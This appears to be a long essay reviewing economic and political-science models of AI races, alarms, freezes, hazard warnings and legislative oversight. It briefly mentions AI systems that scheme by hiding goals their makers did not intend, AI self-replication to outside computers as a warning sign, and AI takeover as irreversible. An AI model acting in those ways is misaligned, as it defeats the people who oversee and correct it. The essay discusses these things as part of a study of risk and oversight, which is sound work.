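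The best plan is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least harm. Adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, but almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%, because a more powerful technology also does more damage. The formula for adoption times implies that the faster technology should enter the first sectors sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but reach the most dangerous ones later. Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm. One remedy is to let firms use the technology freely in low-risk sectors and ban it elsewhere until a set date.

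The case for such long delays depends on news arriving at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But if people learn mainly by using AI, and can withdraw it when something goes wrong, early adoption brings the news sooner and there is less reason to wait.

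The learning rate is also far too slow for a race that may end within a few years. After four years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls only from 20% to 17%. A company that expects AGI in four years would therefore learn little from seeing no disaster before then. It should wait for an alarm only if real danger would very probably set one off in that time.

### Hurrying before a freeze

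An expected restriction can speed up the activity it will restrict. Suppose the owner of an oil field would earn as much, in today's money, from selling a barrel now as from selling it in ten years. If a climate law then looks 30% likely to prevent the later sale, that sale loses 30% of its expected value, so the owner has a reason to pump now. When many owners do this, the price falls and people burn more oil. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this effect the green paradox.

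Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, tested the paradox on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions. They compared daily changes in oil prices with daily changes in the betting odds in 2009 and 2010 that the bill would pass. When passage became more likely, the price of oil for future delivery fell, especially for the most distant dates. Lower oil prices might instead have made the bill easier to pass, but the relationship was even stronger on days when the odds moved a great deal, usually because of committee meetings scheduled well in advance.

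Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised the world's current oil consumption by 2%, and that the deliberations alone raised it by 8 million tonnes, or roughly one day's use. Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, found a similar effect in coal. Coal futures rose when the Senate's climate effort collapsed in April 2010, and the effort may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions beforehand. Norman and Schlenker point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill happened in the same week as the collapse, which makes the rise in coal futures harder to attribute to the collapse.

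Resource owners do not always manage to rush their sales before an expected restriction. In *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) examined the US Acid Rain Program, which capped sulphur dioxide from power plants some years after it was announced. Coal prices fell after the announcement, as the theory predicts, and power plants may have burned somewhat more coal. But there was no sign that they switched to dirtier coal before the cap took effect. Di Maria and colleagues conclude that market conditions and other regulations prevented a green paradox.

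Fishing is a closer comparison with an AI race because fishers compete for the same catch. In *The blue paradox*, McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2018) used satellite data to follow boats around the Phoenix Islands in the Pacific before a marine reserve there closed to fishing. Fishers more than doubled their effort once the area was earmarked for protection. According to McDermott and colleagues, the extra fishing equaled a year and a half of the fishing the reserve would later ban.

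An apparent rush to act before a restriction can have another cause. *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, a study of a marine monument off the northeastern United States, describes tuna boats that appeared in the area after the closure was announced, although none had fished there at that time of year in the previous two years. Boats just outside the boundary also fished more, because conditions in the region were good that autumn. Showing that AI companies had sped up ahead of a freeze would require a similar comparison, perhaps with companies the freeze would not cover, and nobody seems to have made one.

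The comparison with AI has limits because an AI company, unlike an oil owner, has no fixed stock to move from the future to the present. It hurries to improve its position relative to its rivals. It may also have little room to speed up. If the racing companies in Gan's model raised capability research from 50% to 70% of their computing power, the formula implies that they would finish the takeoff period in about 16 months instead of 18. They would have to take that computing power from customers or safety research, but two months might be enough to decide who is ahead when a freeze comes.

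### What a lead is worth when the race stops

How much a company gains from being ahead depends on what the freeze does to its lead. The following illustration does not come from a published model. Suppose an alarm has a hazard rate μ and stops the race when it comes. A prize V is then divided, with a share s going to the leader and 1 − s to the follower, and companies discount the future at a rate r. The freeze makes a lead worth

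μ/(r + μ) · (2s − 1)V

The second factor is the difference between the two companies' shares. The first reduces it because the alarm may be years away. With V = 100 and r = 10% a year, the lead has these values:

| What the freeze does | Alarm hazard 5% a year | Alarm hazard 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leader gets 80% of the prize | 20 | 40 |
| Both companies get half | 0 | 0 |
| Leader gets 80% but pays 80 in damages | −7 | −13 |

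A more likely alarm doubles the value of leading if the freeze preserves the leader's position. A ban on training anything more powerful than today's best systems might do this, because the leader could keep selling a product that nobody else was allowed to match. As Fudenberg and Koh note, some critics of the recent proposals to pace AI development warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Companies that expect this have a reason to become established quickly.

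If the freeze lets the follower catch up, the lead is worth nothing once the alarm comes. If the leader has to pay for the damage, perhaps because the most capable system is the most likely to have caused it, the lead becomes a disadvantage. In either case, companies are less eager to be ahead when an alarm looks more likely.

Leads in a fast-moving industry rarely last. If a company can expect to lose its lead at a rate of 50% a year, the values in the first row fall from 20 and 40 to about 5 and 15. A distant alarm then gives companies little reason to hurry today, because another company will probably be ahead by the time the alarm comes. Companies are more likely to start rushing when they think a freeze is close.

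The formula also leaves out the prize for finishing the race. Suppose AGI has a hazard rate of 20% a year, and the company ahead when AGI arrives gains 100 more than its rival. The race ends when AGI arrives or the alarm occurs, whichever comes first. Ignoring changes of leader, the lead is worth 67 if no alarm is possible. If the alarm also has a hazard rate of 20% a year, the lead is worth 40 if the companies split the prize equally when the alarm freezes the race, 64 if the leader gets 80% of it, and 72 if the leader gets 90%.

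In this fuller version, an expected freeze speeds up the race only if it would give the leader more than about 83% of the prize. Otherwise, companies that expect a freeze have less reason to hurry, because the freeze may cancel the larger prize they were racing for. The analogy with oil therefore shows that an expected freeze can speed up the race, but not that it usually does.

Companies will hurry to get ahead of a freeze only if they also believe that governments will act. If they expect governments to do nothing, then by Tan's argument the alarm would do little to slow the race either.

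### Leaving safety work until the alarm

A company that trusts the alarm can also use it as a reason to put off safety work. Suppose the work costs 10 whether it is done now or later, there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and an unprepared company would then lose 200. A company that waits pays for the work only if the danger is real and the alarm comes in time, but it loses 200 if the danger is real and the alarm comes too late. Waiting has the lower expected cost if the chance of a timely alarm is above about 79%.

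The threshold falls if other people bear part of the harm. A company that would suffer half of the harm should wait if the chance of a timely alarm is above 56%. A company that would suffer only a fifth would not do the work early even if no alarm were possible. It may therefore be reasonable for companies, given their own interests, to rely on an alarm that is far too unreliable for everyone else.

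A timely alarm is also less likely than it may appear. Suppose the alarm's hazard rate is 20% a year, AGI is six years away and the work takes two years. The alarm then has to come within the first four years, and the chance of that is 55%. If a funder had already trained researchers who could do the work in six months, the chance would rise to 67%. Such preparation makes a late start less dangerous but also gives the company that bears half the harm a reason to start late.

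Trust in an alarm may also encourage reckless deployment. Stafford and colleagues find that making a powerful technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because states that had held back then decide to deploy it. In one of their examples, if a state has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys its most powerful version, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead of the other. If the chance is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

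Suppose states believe an alarm would let them shut down a dangerous system in time, and this belief lowers their estimate of the risk from 21% to 16%. By the example's logic, they would stop holding back. If the alarm then failed, they would face the original risk with the more dangerous systems already in use. Stafford and colleagues find that large improvements in safety do lower the total risk, so the problem is an alarm that reassures people but doesn't protect them well enough.

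### Promises to act on a named sign

Companies or governments could agree in advance to act if a specified warning sign appears. For example, they might promise to stop training larger models if a test shows that an AI system can copy itself to outside computers. Such a commitment requires little until the sign appears, so companies that disagree about the danger can all accept it. A company that thinks the sign will never appear does not expect to have to act.

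The promise is easiest to believe if keeping it will be in everyone's interest when the time comes. In the earlier example of two companies that can race or pace, each earns 3 if both pace. If both conclude from the sign that racing alone would earn 2 instead of 4, each prefers to keep a promise to pace as long as the other does. The promise is still useful because it lets each company know what to expect from the other. If neither changes its mind after the sign, racing alone still earns 4, so a company gains 1 by breaking its promise, and only a penalty larger than 1 will stop it.

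Each company must also be able to check that the other is keeping the promise. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states could do this for superintelligence, because a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the rest of the economy. Verification has historically worked under those conditions. The argument is less convincing for a promise among AI companies, whose most advanced systems may come from the same data centres as their ordinary products.

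Leaving each side able to retaliate can also make a promise credible. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which a laggard gives up the most dangerous research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They compare it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries are able to develop nuclear weapons but only nine have, though alliances with nuclear powers also help explain this.

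Paying the laggard to stay out of the race would not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. Once the leader was far enough ahead, the laggard could no longer threaten to rejoin the race, so the leader would stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that the threat of future racing can support restraint now.

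Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. But it does not require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

A credible promise to stop when the alarm comes would make restraint afterward more certain, but it can still start a rush beforehand. Suppose companies doubt that governments would enforce a freeze, and put its hazard rate at 5% a year. A binding agreement to stop wherever they are when the alarm comes might raise their estimate to 20%. In the simple version of the freeze illustration, the value of a lead would then double from 20 to 40, which would give companies a stronger reason to get ahead before the alarm.

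To avoid this, the agreement must specify both when to stop and what happens to the lead. It could require the leader to share its findings once the sign appears. Gan's model includes a permanent version of this rule, in which every company publishes its capability research immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger that its own research adds, so companies slow down to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, publication would be slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals.

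The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, does not settle either question. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties or limit on speed. A company that expected nothing stricter after an alarm would have no reason to speed up before the alarm or to slow down.

An agreement could also set a fixed ceiling on capability instead of requiring every company to stop where it is. Companies below the ceiling could keep working until they reached it, so a lead at the time of the alarm would soon disappear. But a leader whose system was already above the ceiling would have to withdraw it, and would probably refuse to sign. Such an agreement is therefore easiest to negotiate while every company is still below the ceiling and none can be sure of reaching it first.

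## Whether a company will report danger, and how its rivals respond

The company that builds a dangerous capability is often the first to see it, and others may learn of the danger only if that company reports it. A report lets others protect themselves, but it can also bring the company bad publicity and legal trouble, and show rivals how advanced its research is.

*Unmitigated?* (2026) finds that most of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a company that manages its risks quietly from one that ignores them. The few companies that do acknowledge risks gain little credit and may attract criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal.

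### What a rival learns from a warning

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that has found verifiable evidence of a hazard. For example, its AI might find serious flaws in widely used software during a test, as Anthropic reported of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the company publishes a warning, defenders can patch the flaws, but a rival will also learn that the company's AI can find them.

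The company in the model may or may not be advanced, which means having reached a milestone that a rival could still match in time to compete. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. Let q be the probability that a company with such a finding is advanced. Publishing a warning costs k, for work such as checking the evidence and removing details that attackers could use, and k varies at random between 0 and a maximum C. The warning earns a reward b, which combines the company's own benefit from better defences with anything that others offer it for reporting. Compared with silence, a warning is worth

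b − k − K · x

where x is the probability that the warning triggers pursuit, and K is what the company loses if it does. The loss is K_H for an advanced company and K_L for any other. K_H is larger because an advanced company has a more valuable lead to lose.

The rival gains v_H by speeding up if the company is advanced and v_L if it is not. Speeding up costs c, plus a further h if the hazard is real, because hurried research is then more likely to cause an accident that also hurts the rival. After a verified warning, the rival therefore wants to speed up if it thinks the chance that the company is advanced is above

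u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L)

For example, if speeding up gains 10 against an advanced company and nothing against any other, with c = 3 and h = 1, then u = 0.4. Ding assumes a rival with no news would keep to its planned pace.

A warning thus has two opposite effects on the rival. The confirmed danger makes hurrying more costly, and the likely progress makes it more attractive. If q is no higher than u, the danger matters more and warnings never trigger pursuit. If q is higher, the probability of pursuit is

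x = b/b†, or 1 if b is above b†

b† = K_H + (1 − q) · u · (K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

where b† is the critical reward, at which pursuit becomes certain.

### Why advanced companies stay silent more often

Suppose q is 0.6, u is 0.4, pursuit costs an advanced company 2 and any other company 1, and the maximum reporting cost is 5. The critical reward is then 2 + 0.16/0.2 = 2.8.

In this example, the actual reward for a warning is 1.4. If the rival never responded to warnings, every company would warn whenever doing so cost less than 1.4, which is 28% of the time. Advanced companies would then send 60% of the warnings, more than the 40% the rival needs to justify pursuing, so it would start to pursue. If it always pursued, an advanced company that warned would lose 2 and earn only 1.4, so it would never warn. The rival would then stop pursuing, because all warnings would come from less advanced companies.

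In equilibrium, the rival pursues after half of warnings. An advanced company then expects to lose 1 from pursuit, so it warns only if the reporting cost is below 0.4, which is 8% of the time. A less advanced company expects to lose 0.5 and warns 18% of the time. Advanced companies find more of the hazards but report a smaller share of those they find. They send exactly 40% of the warnings, the share at which the rival does equally well by pursuing or not.

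Doubling the reward to 2.8 doubles the reporting rates, to 16% for advanced companies and 36% for others. It also leads the rival to pursue after every warning instead of half of them, so the share of hazards that lead to pursuit quadruples from 6% to 24%. The rival's belief that a warning comes from an advanced company stays at 40%, because more frequent pursuit deters some advanced companies from reporting. If the rival had kept pursuing only half the time, enough additional advanced companies would have reported to raise that belief to 54%.

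A regulator who paid for warnings could therefore see that the warnings were still accurate and came from the same mix of companies, but miss that they were speeding up the race.

There is some evidence that companies chase signs of progress. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting a focused effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But those rumours did not involve any danger. Public records do not show whether Anthropic's warning about Mythos changed OpenAI's schedule. Anthropic also published some of the model's test results, so rivals did not have to infer its progress from the warning alone.

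### When warnings still lower the risk

A warning that sometimes triggers pursuit can still make an accident less likely, because defenders act on it too. In Ding's numerical example, defences lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 4, so a warning reduces risk if it triggers pursuit less than 75% of the time.

The table applies those figures to the example above, on the assumption that each percentage point of risk removed is worth 0.25 to the company, because the company would also suffer from the accident. Better defences alone then give the company a reward of 0.75, and any further reward comes from outside the company.

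| Total reward | Warnings that trigger pursuit | Advanced companies that warn | Other companies that warn | Change in accident risk per hazard found (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 27% | 4% | 10% | −0.124 |
| 1.05 | 37.5% | 6% | 13.5% | −0.135 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 8% | 18% | −0.120 |
| 2.1 | 75% | 12% | 27% | 0 |
| 2.8 | 100% | 16% | 36% | +0.240 |

In the first row, the company's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident. Ding proves that voluntary warnings always lower the expected risk in this case, because a company would accept the reporting cost and the chance of pursuit only if it expected the warning to prevent more danger than it creates.

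An outside reward for warning removes that guarantee. A small reward still helps, because the company ignores how its warnings benefit everyone else and so warns too rarely without one. In the table, the best outside reward is 0.3, and a reward above 1.35 makes warnings harmful on balance. The guarantee also fails if a warning protects the company's own customers while pursuit endangers other people.

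If the total reward is no more than 1, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because every company expects its rival to take a warning as proof of advanced progress and respond with pursuit. Ding argues that this equilibrium is fragile, because a less advanced company has more to gain by warning, and the rival should realise that the first warning probably comes from such a company. But a rival that has never seen a warning may not reason this far.

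A more frightening hazard can remove the problem. If h rises from 1 to 3, u rises to 0.6 and warnings no longer trigger pursuit. But h includes only the accident risk that the rival adds by hurrying. If the rival thinks its own speed doesn't affect whether the disaster happens, h is zero however terrible the disaster would be. Tan found the same cancellation in the last stage of a race.

### Reporting in confidence

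A company can also tell defenders about a hazard without telling its rivals. Suppose a company in the example can choose between a public warning with a reward of 1.4 and a confidential report that reaches fewer defenders. The report lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, so the reward is 1.15.

When companies can also report in confidence, the rival pursues after 12.5% of public warnings, down from 50%. A public warning gives a company a payoff 0.25 higher than a confidential report does, but pursuit lowers an advanced company's payoff by 2. If the probability of pursuit were above 0.25/2, or 12.5%, every advanced company would report in confidence. Only less advanced companies would then warn publicly, so the rival would have no reason to pursue.

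Advanced companies now report 23% of the hazards they find, up from 8%, and make about half of those reports in confidence. Other companies report 25.5%, all in public. The reduction in accident risk per hazard found grows almost fivefold, from 0.12 to 0.57 points. An equal outside reward for both kinds of report is also no longer dangerous, because it does not change the extra 0.25 from going public.

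A legal duty to report would widen the difference between public and confidential reporting. If companies had to publish every hazard, the rival would know that 60% of the reports came from advanced companies and would always pursue. In the example, each report would then raise accident risk by 1 point. If companies instead had to report every hazard in confidence, each report would lower accident risk by 2 points.

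These results assume that confidential reports never leak. They also leave out the alarm a public warning can raise. A confidential report may get software patched, but it cannot create common knowledge, so governments, funders and other companies carry on as before. If most serious findings are reported confidentially, the public record will make the technology look safer than it is, and companies will face less pressure from visible incidents.

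Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing broad findings widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some also wanted legal protection for anyone who reports a risk before there is a fix, since companies otherwise have strong reasons to suppress the information. In Ding's model, such protection is an outside reward. It would increase pursuit if it covered only public warnings, but not if it covered both channels equally. Rivals may learn something about progress from even a vague public notice of a serious hazard.

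*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fear of antitrust action may also deter AI companies from sharing safety information directly with each other, even when sharing would help all of them.

### The suspicion that warnings are marketing

The rival in Ding's model never doubts that the hazard is real, but actual rivals do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues more broadly that a warning of extinction also advertises the product's extraordinary power. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) complains that companies have repeatedly raised alarms without evidence, and that the public no longer knows what to believe.

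Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed.

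The survey is good evidence against the charge that companies invented the danger, but it does less to dispel suspicion of any particular warning. A company head can sincerely fear AI and still let the marketing department choose the date and wording of an announcement. The survey also cannot show whether a given model is as dangerous as its maker claims.

Calls for regulation invite the same suspicion. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may want common rules because the rules would relieve the pressure to cut safety to keep up. This motive is self-interested, but a company that has it doesn't need to exaggerate the danger if the danger is already large.

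Even a true warning can do harm if it helps a company sell products. Ding's guarantee no longer holds when a company receives outside rewards such as publicity, so a company that gains customers by warning may do so even when the pursuit it provokes outweighs the help to defenders. It is therefore reasonable to be suspicious of warnings that serve as marketing, both because they may be dishonest and because they may make people less safe.

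### Warnings that fail to move a rival

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), concerns what happens when rivals have such suspicions. Two companies each have a private early warning system, a set of tests that may reveal a coming danger. Each company decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

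The companies can end up in what the paper calls a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Because companies fear losing their place in the race, they set too high a threshold for acting on risk, and even a compelling warning then fails to start joint action.

A simple example, which is not from the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose a disaster would cost each company 100, and a safety project costs 5 and removes half of the risk. A company that runs the project alone also falls behind and loses another 20, while being ahead brings no gain. If the other company is running the project, a company benefits from joining in when the risk is above 10%. If the other is not, it benefits from starting only when the risk is above 50%. The response to a warning that puts the risk at 30% therefore depends on what the companies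 were already doing. Two companies that have not started the project will not start, but two that have already started will continue.

A company that sees its rival ignoring a 30% risk may be tempted to make the warning sound worse. In the ICML model, selective disclosure meant to amplify a warning can instead destroy trust in the evidence. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance of serious danger, and that a test gives an alarming result 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% if it is not. If the company runs only one test and the result is alarming, the rival's estimate rises to 43%. If the rival knows that the company ran ten tests and published only the most alarming result, its estimate rises to just 22%, because ten tests would usually produce at least one alarming result even without the danger.

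This also makes honest companies' reports less convincing. If the rival thinks the company is equally likely to have run one test or to have reported the worst of ten, the same result raises the rival's estimate to only 27%. Publishing the full list of tests before running them would help, because the rival could then see whether any results were missing.

According to the ICML paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. One likely reason is that a company that exaggerates is then more likely to get caught. If a company gains 10 by fooling a rival and loses 30 by getting caught, exaggerating is worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is below 25%. A rival that will soon be able to run the same test can assume that the company would not take that risk. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins similarly found that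 the threat of checks or penalties can make alarms credible to lawmakers.

This is a problem for early alarms because the company furthest ahead will usually see a danger first, but its rivals may be a year from being able to check. By the time they can, much of the lead time will be gone. The outside evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh suggest could shorten the delay if rivals trust them. The paper also offers a procedure for scoring early warnings, based on a published safety case about scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and scheming is an AI's hidden pursuit of goals that its makers did not intend.

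### When rivals know who is ahead

A credible warning usually reveals something about capability too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what that knowledge does to a race. They start from the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which teams give up safety for speed, and add luck. A state whose score is ahead by Δ wins with probability

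1/(1 + e^(−mΔ))

where m is the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. When small leads matter more, cutting corners pays better, so decisive races are generally more dangerous.

Each state may know no one's capability, only its own, or everyone's. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, because a state that cannot tell whether it is strong or weak has little reason to gamble. Making capabilities public can make the race safer or more dangerous than keeping them secret, because states that turn out to be far apart compete less, while states that turn out to be close cut safety sharply. In the main example, publicity makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that.

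In a perfectly decisive race with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 3, their formulas give a 27% chance of disaster if capabilities are public and 13% if each state knows only its own. But if capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the chances are 81% and 82%. Publicity is dangerous when the states are close in capability. If capabilities vary widely, that is much more likely than both states being weak, which is when secrecy is dangerous.

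Decisiveness probably rises during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily to get one sooner. By this argument, revealing capabilities is likely to calm a race early and intensify it near the end. Tan expects monitoring to have the same effect.

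Claims that nobody can check may be worse than silence or proof. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages, apparently hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force already believed it was behind, and the United States built missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible evidence of the true numbers might have prevented the buildup. The case is weak evidence for their theory, because they chose it to illustrate their model and American leaders had other reasons to build missiles, but it does show how an exaggerated claim of progress can provoke the race it was meant to discourage.

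### Checking the danger and checking the lead

Much of the disagreement among these models comes from different assumptions about what a rival can check. In Ding's model, the rival can verify the danger perfectly but has to guess how much progress has been made. In the ICML model, the evidence of danger is uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out warnings and compare races in which capabilities are known with races in which they are hidden. They acknowledge as a limitation that states in their model do not choose what to reveal.

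The effect of better verification therefore depends on what is verified. Proof of the danger makes a rival more willing to hold back, both in the ICML model and through h in Ding's, but proof of the company's progress can encourage the rival to pursue if the lead is small. A good warning system would certify the hazard while revealing as little as possible about how the company's AI works or how well it performs on other tasks. For many hazards this may be impossible, because the dangerous capability is itself the progress the company has made.

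Together, the models suggest that a rival just behind the leader is the most likely to believe a warning, because it can nearly verify it. That rival also has the best chance of catching up, so it may have the most to gain from pursuit. A distant rival is less dangerous because it may doubt the warning and can do little to exploit it. Ding notes that if the lead were impossible to close, news of progress would discourage the rival instead.

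Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, quotes a model in which faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can at first make restraint harder. When trust is intermediate, a company that can quickly check on its rival may wait for proof before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping becomes stable again once detection is fast enough. When trust is low, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster.

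### Predictions that researchers could test

Ding predicts that advanced companies withhold more of what they find. To test this, an oversight body would need confidential records of all the companies' safety evaluations, including those that led to no warning. Researchers could then compare the hazards each company found with the ones it published.

A national law making public reporting compulsory could provide another test. Rivals should respond more often to each report than they did to voluntary warnings, because more reports would come from advanced companies. In the worked example, pursuit would rise from 50% to 100%. The comparison would fail if companies avoided running tests whose results they might have to publish.

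Rewards for reporting should also increase the number of warnings and the pursuit that follows each one. The prediction that the rival's belief stays exactly constant is less robust, because it requires all rivals to have the same threshold u. If their costs of speeding up differ, Ding finds that a higher reward raises the belief somewhat, though less than it would if pursuit stayed the same.

Researchers could test the ICML and Ding models against each other by looking at which rivals respond to a warning, and how. If credibility matters most, companies that can almost reproduce the dangerous result should start safety projects, but if progress matters most, they should bring forward their next training runs. A company might do both, so researchers would need to know how it divided its computing power before and after the warning.

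Emery-Xu and colleagues predict that two companies will spend less time safety-testing their next models when published results show they are almost level late in a race, and more time when the results show a wide gap. The number of days between the end of training and release would be a rough measure of testing time.

All these tests require records of what companies had planned before they heard the news. A training run that begins a month after a rival's warning may have been planned a year earlier. A company that gives defenders wider access to its tools is also not necessarily racing. There are few leading companies and few serious warnings, so a handful of unusual cases could decide the result.

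## Why governments wait for alarms

A government can look for dangerous AI itself, by sending inspectors, running its own tests and demanding records, rather than wait for a company to report it. But legislators often leave the searching to other people. Political scientists have studied why for four decades, mostly by looking at how the US Congress supervises federal agencies.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

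*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two styles of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for misconduct themselves, and in fire-alarm oversight they wait for complaints from people an agency has harmed. These complaints only have to reach a legislator, whereas Yudkowsky's alarm has to convince everyone at once.

McCubbins explains in *Abdication or Delegation?* that legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. A month spent checking an agency may turn up nothing, or a problem that no voter cares about. A complaint shows that somebody cares, and the legislator who fixes the problem can take credit. The same reasoning discourages routine inspections for dangerous AI. If years of inspection prevented a disaster, voters would never see it and would have little reason to thank anyone.

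Waiting for complaints works only if outsiders can see the problem, have a way to be heard, and complain while there is still time to repair the damage. For federal agencies, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 meets the first two conditions fairly well. It requires an agency to announce that it is considering a new rule, invite comments, and explain its decision in light of the evidence, so the agency can't present Congress with a finished policy that already has powerful supporters.

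That law does not cover AI companies. Users can see a released chatbot misbehave, but the results of tests on an unreleased model stay inside the company unless it publishes them or an employee leaks them. People who might die in a future accident have no injury to complain about. A company can also train and release a powerful system before most legislators have heard of it. Some laws proposed in 2026 would partly fill this gap.

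It can be impossible to correct an agency that departs from the law, even when everyone knows it has. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast show why in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, using a model of bargaining between the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose the House wants a regulation's strictness set at 2 on a ten-point scale, the Senate wants 5 and the president wants 8, and they agree on a law that sets it at 5. If the agency enforces the law at 7 instead, the president prefers that to 5 and vetoes any bill to restore the original level. The agency can choose any level between 2 and 8 without risking a correction, unless Congress can override the veto.

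An AI company can create a new situation in the same way. Once businesses and the armed forces depend on a system, at least one of the three may prefer to keep it. Laws also cannot undo some kinds of damage. For example, no government can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, or reverse an AI takeover.

### When legislators believe an alarm

Complaints come from people with something at stake, so legislators must decide whom to believe. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, model a legislator who must accept an agency's proposal or keep the existing policy, without knowing which she would prefer. An informed outsider, who may be lying, tells her that the proposal is better or worse for her. With probability v, a third party then reveals the truth, and an outsider caught lying incurs a penalty t. The legislator can also spend resources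 to investigate for herself.

Suppose she will believe the outsider unless the third party exposes the lie, and let g be what the outsider gains from a successful lie. Lying is then worthwhile only if

(1 − v) · g > v · t

A legislator who hears a warning therefore learns that either it is true or the outsider had a lot to gain from a lie.

The profits from AI can be enormous, so deterring companies from hiding dangers can require very large fines. If a company would gain $1 billion by successfully hiding a danger and has a 10% chance of being exposed, only a fine above $9 billion would deter it. If the chance is 90%, a fine of about $111 million is enough. A government that can check companies' claims is more likely to expose hidden dangers, so it doesn't need fines so large that it would hesitate to impose them.

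An alarm is also more convincing if the person raising it has to give something up. An AI company employee who resigns and gives up $2 million in shares to warn the public probably believes the warning. But the prospect of the same loss will keep other employees quiet. Legislators can also learn from people who share their goals, since those people have little reason to mislead them. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a legislator learns nothing from an alarm if there is no penalty for lying, raising the alarm requires no sacrifice, and there is no chance that the two share goals or that the claim will be verified.

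Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, doubts that shared preferences help much in practice. Congress knows that the groups that gain or lose most from a regulation usually hold more extreme views than it does. Legislators know what the Sierra Club and the National Coal Association each want from air-quality rules, but may be less sure what effect the current rules are having. Similarly, officials can guess what an AI company or a safety campaigner will recommend, but not what the company's best unreleased model can do.

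Lupia and McCubbins suggest setting informed opponents against each other, so that each has a reason to expose the other's lies. This works well when both sides can see the evidence, but critics of AI companies usually can't, and rival companies may be just as keen to avoid regulation.

### What studies of Congress have found

Research since the 1980s supports parts of the theory, but Congress does more patrolling than a simple version predicts. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies as well as responding to alarms. In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin (2023) counted activities besides formal investigations and found much more oversight than earlier scholars had.

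A legislature can hold many hearings about AI without supervising anyone. In *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, MacDonald (2023) studied more than 2,700 hearings that one House committee held between 1969 and 2018, none of them about a particular bill. In a sample of 365, about 45% involved no scrutiny of any agency, and such scrutiny has declined since the late 1980s. In 2015 and 2016, for example, a subcommittee held nine hearings on how new technologies were disrupting markets without examining any agency decisions.

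According to *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*, committees hold oversight hearings mainly when they disagree with an agency and can hold the hearings with little effort. A committee that shares an agency's enthusiasm for AI may therefore ignore a good warning about it.

Legislators who hear an alarm must still decide whether to act, a question Hall and Miler (2008) examine. Doing nothing is often the easy choice, because challenging an agency can take as much staff time as monitoring it, and many groups are complaining at once.

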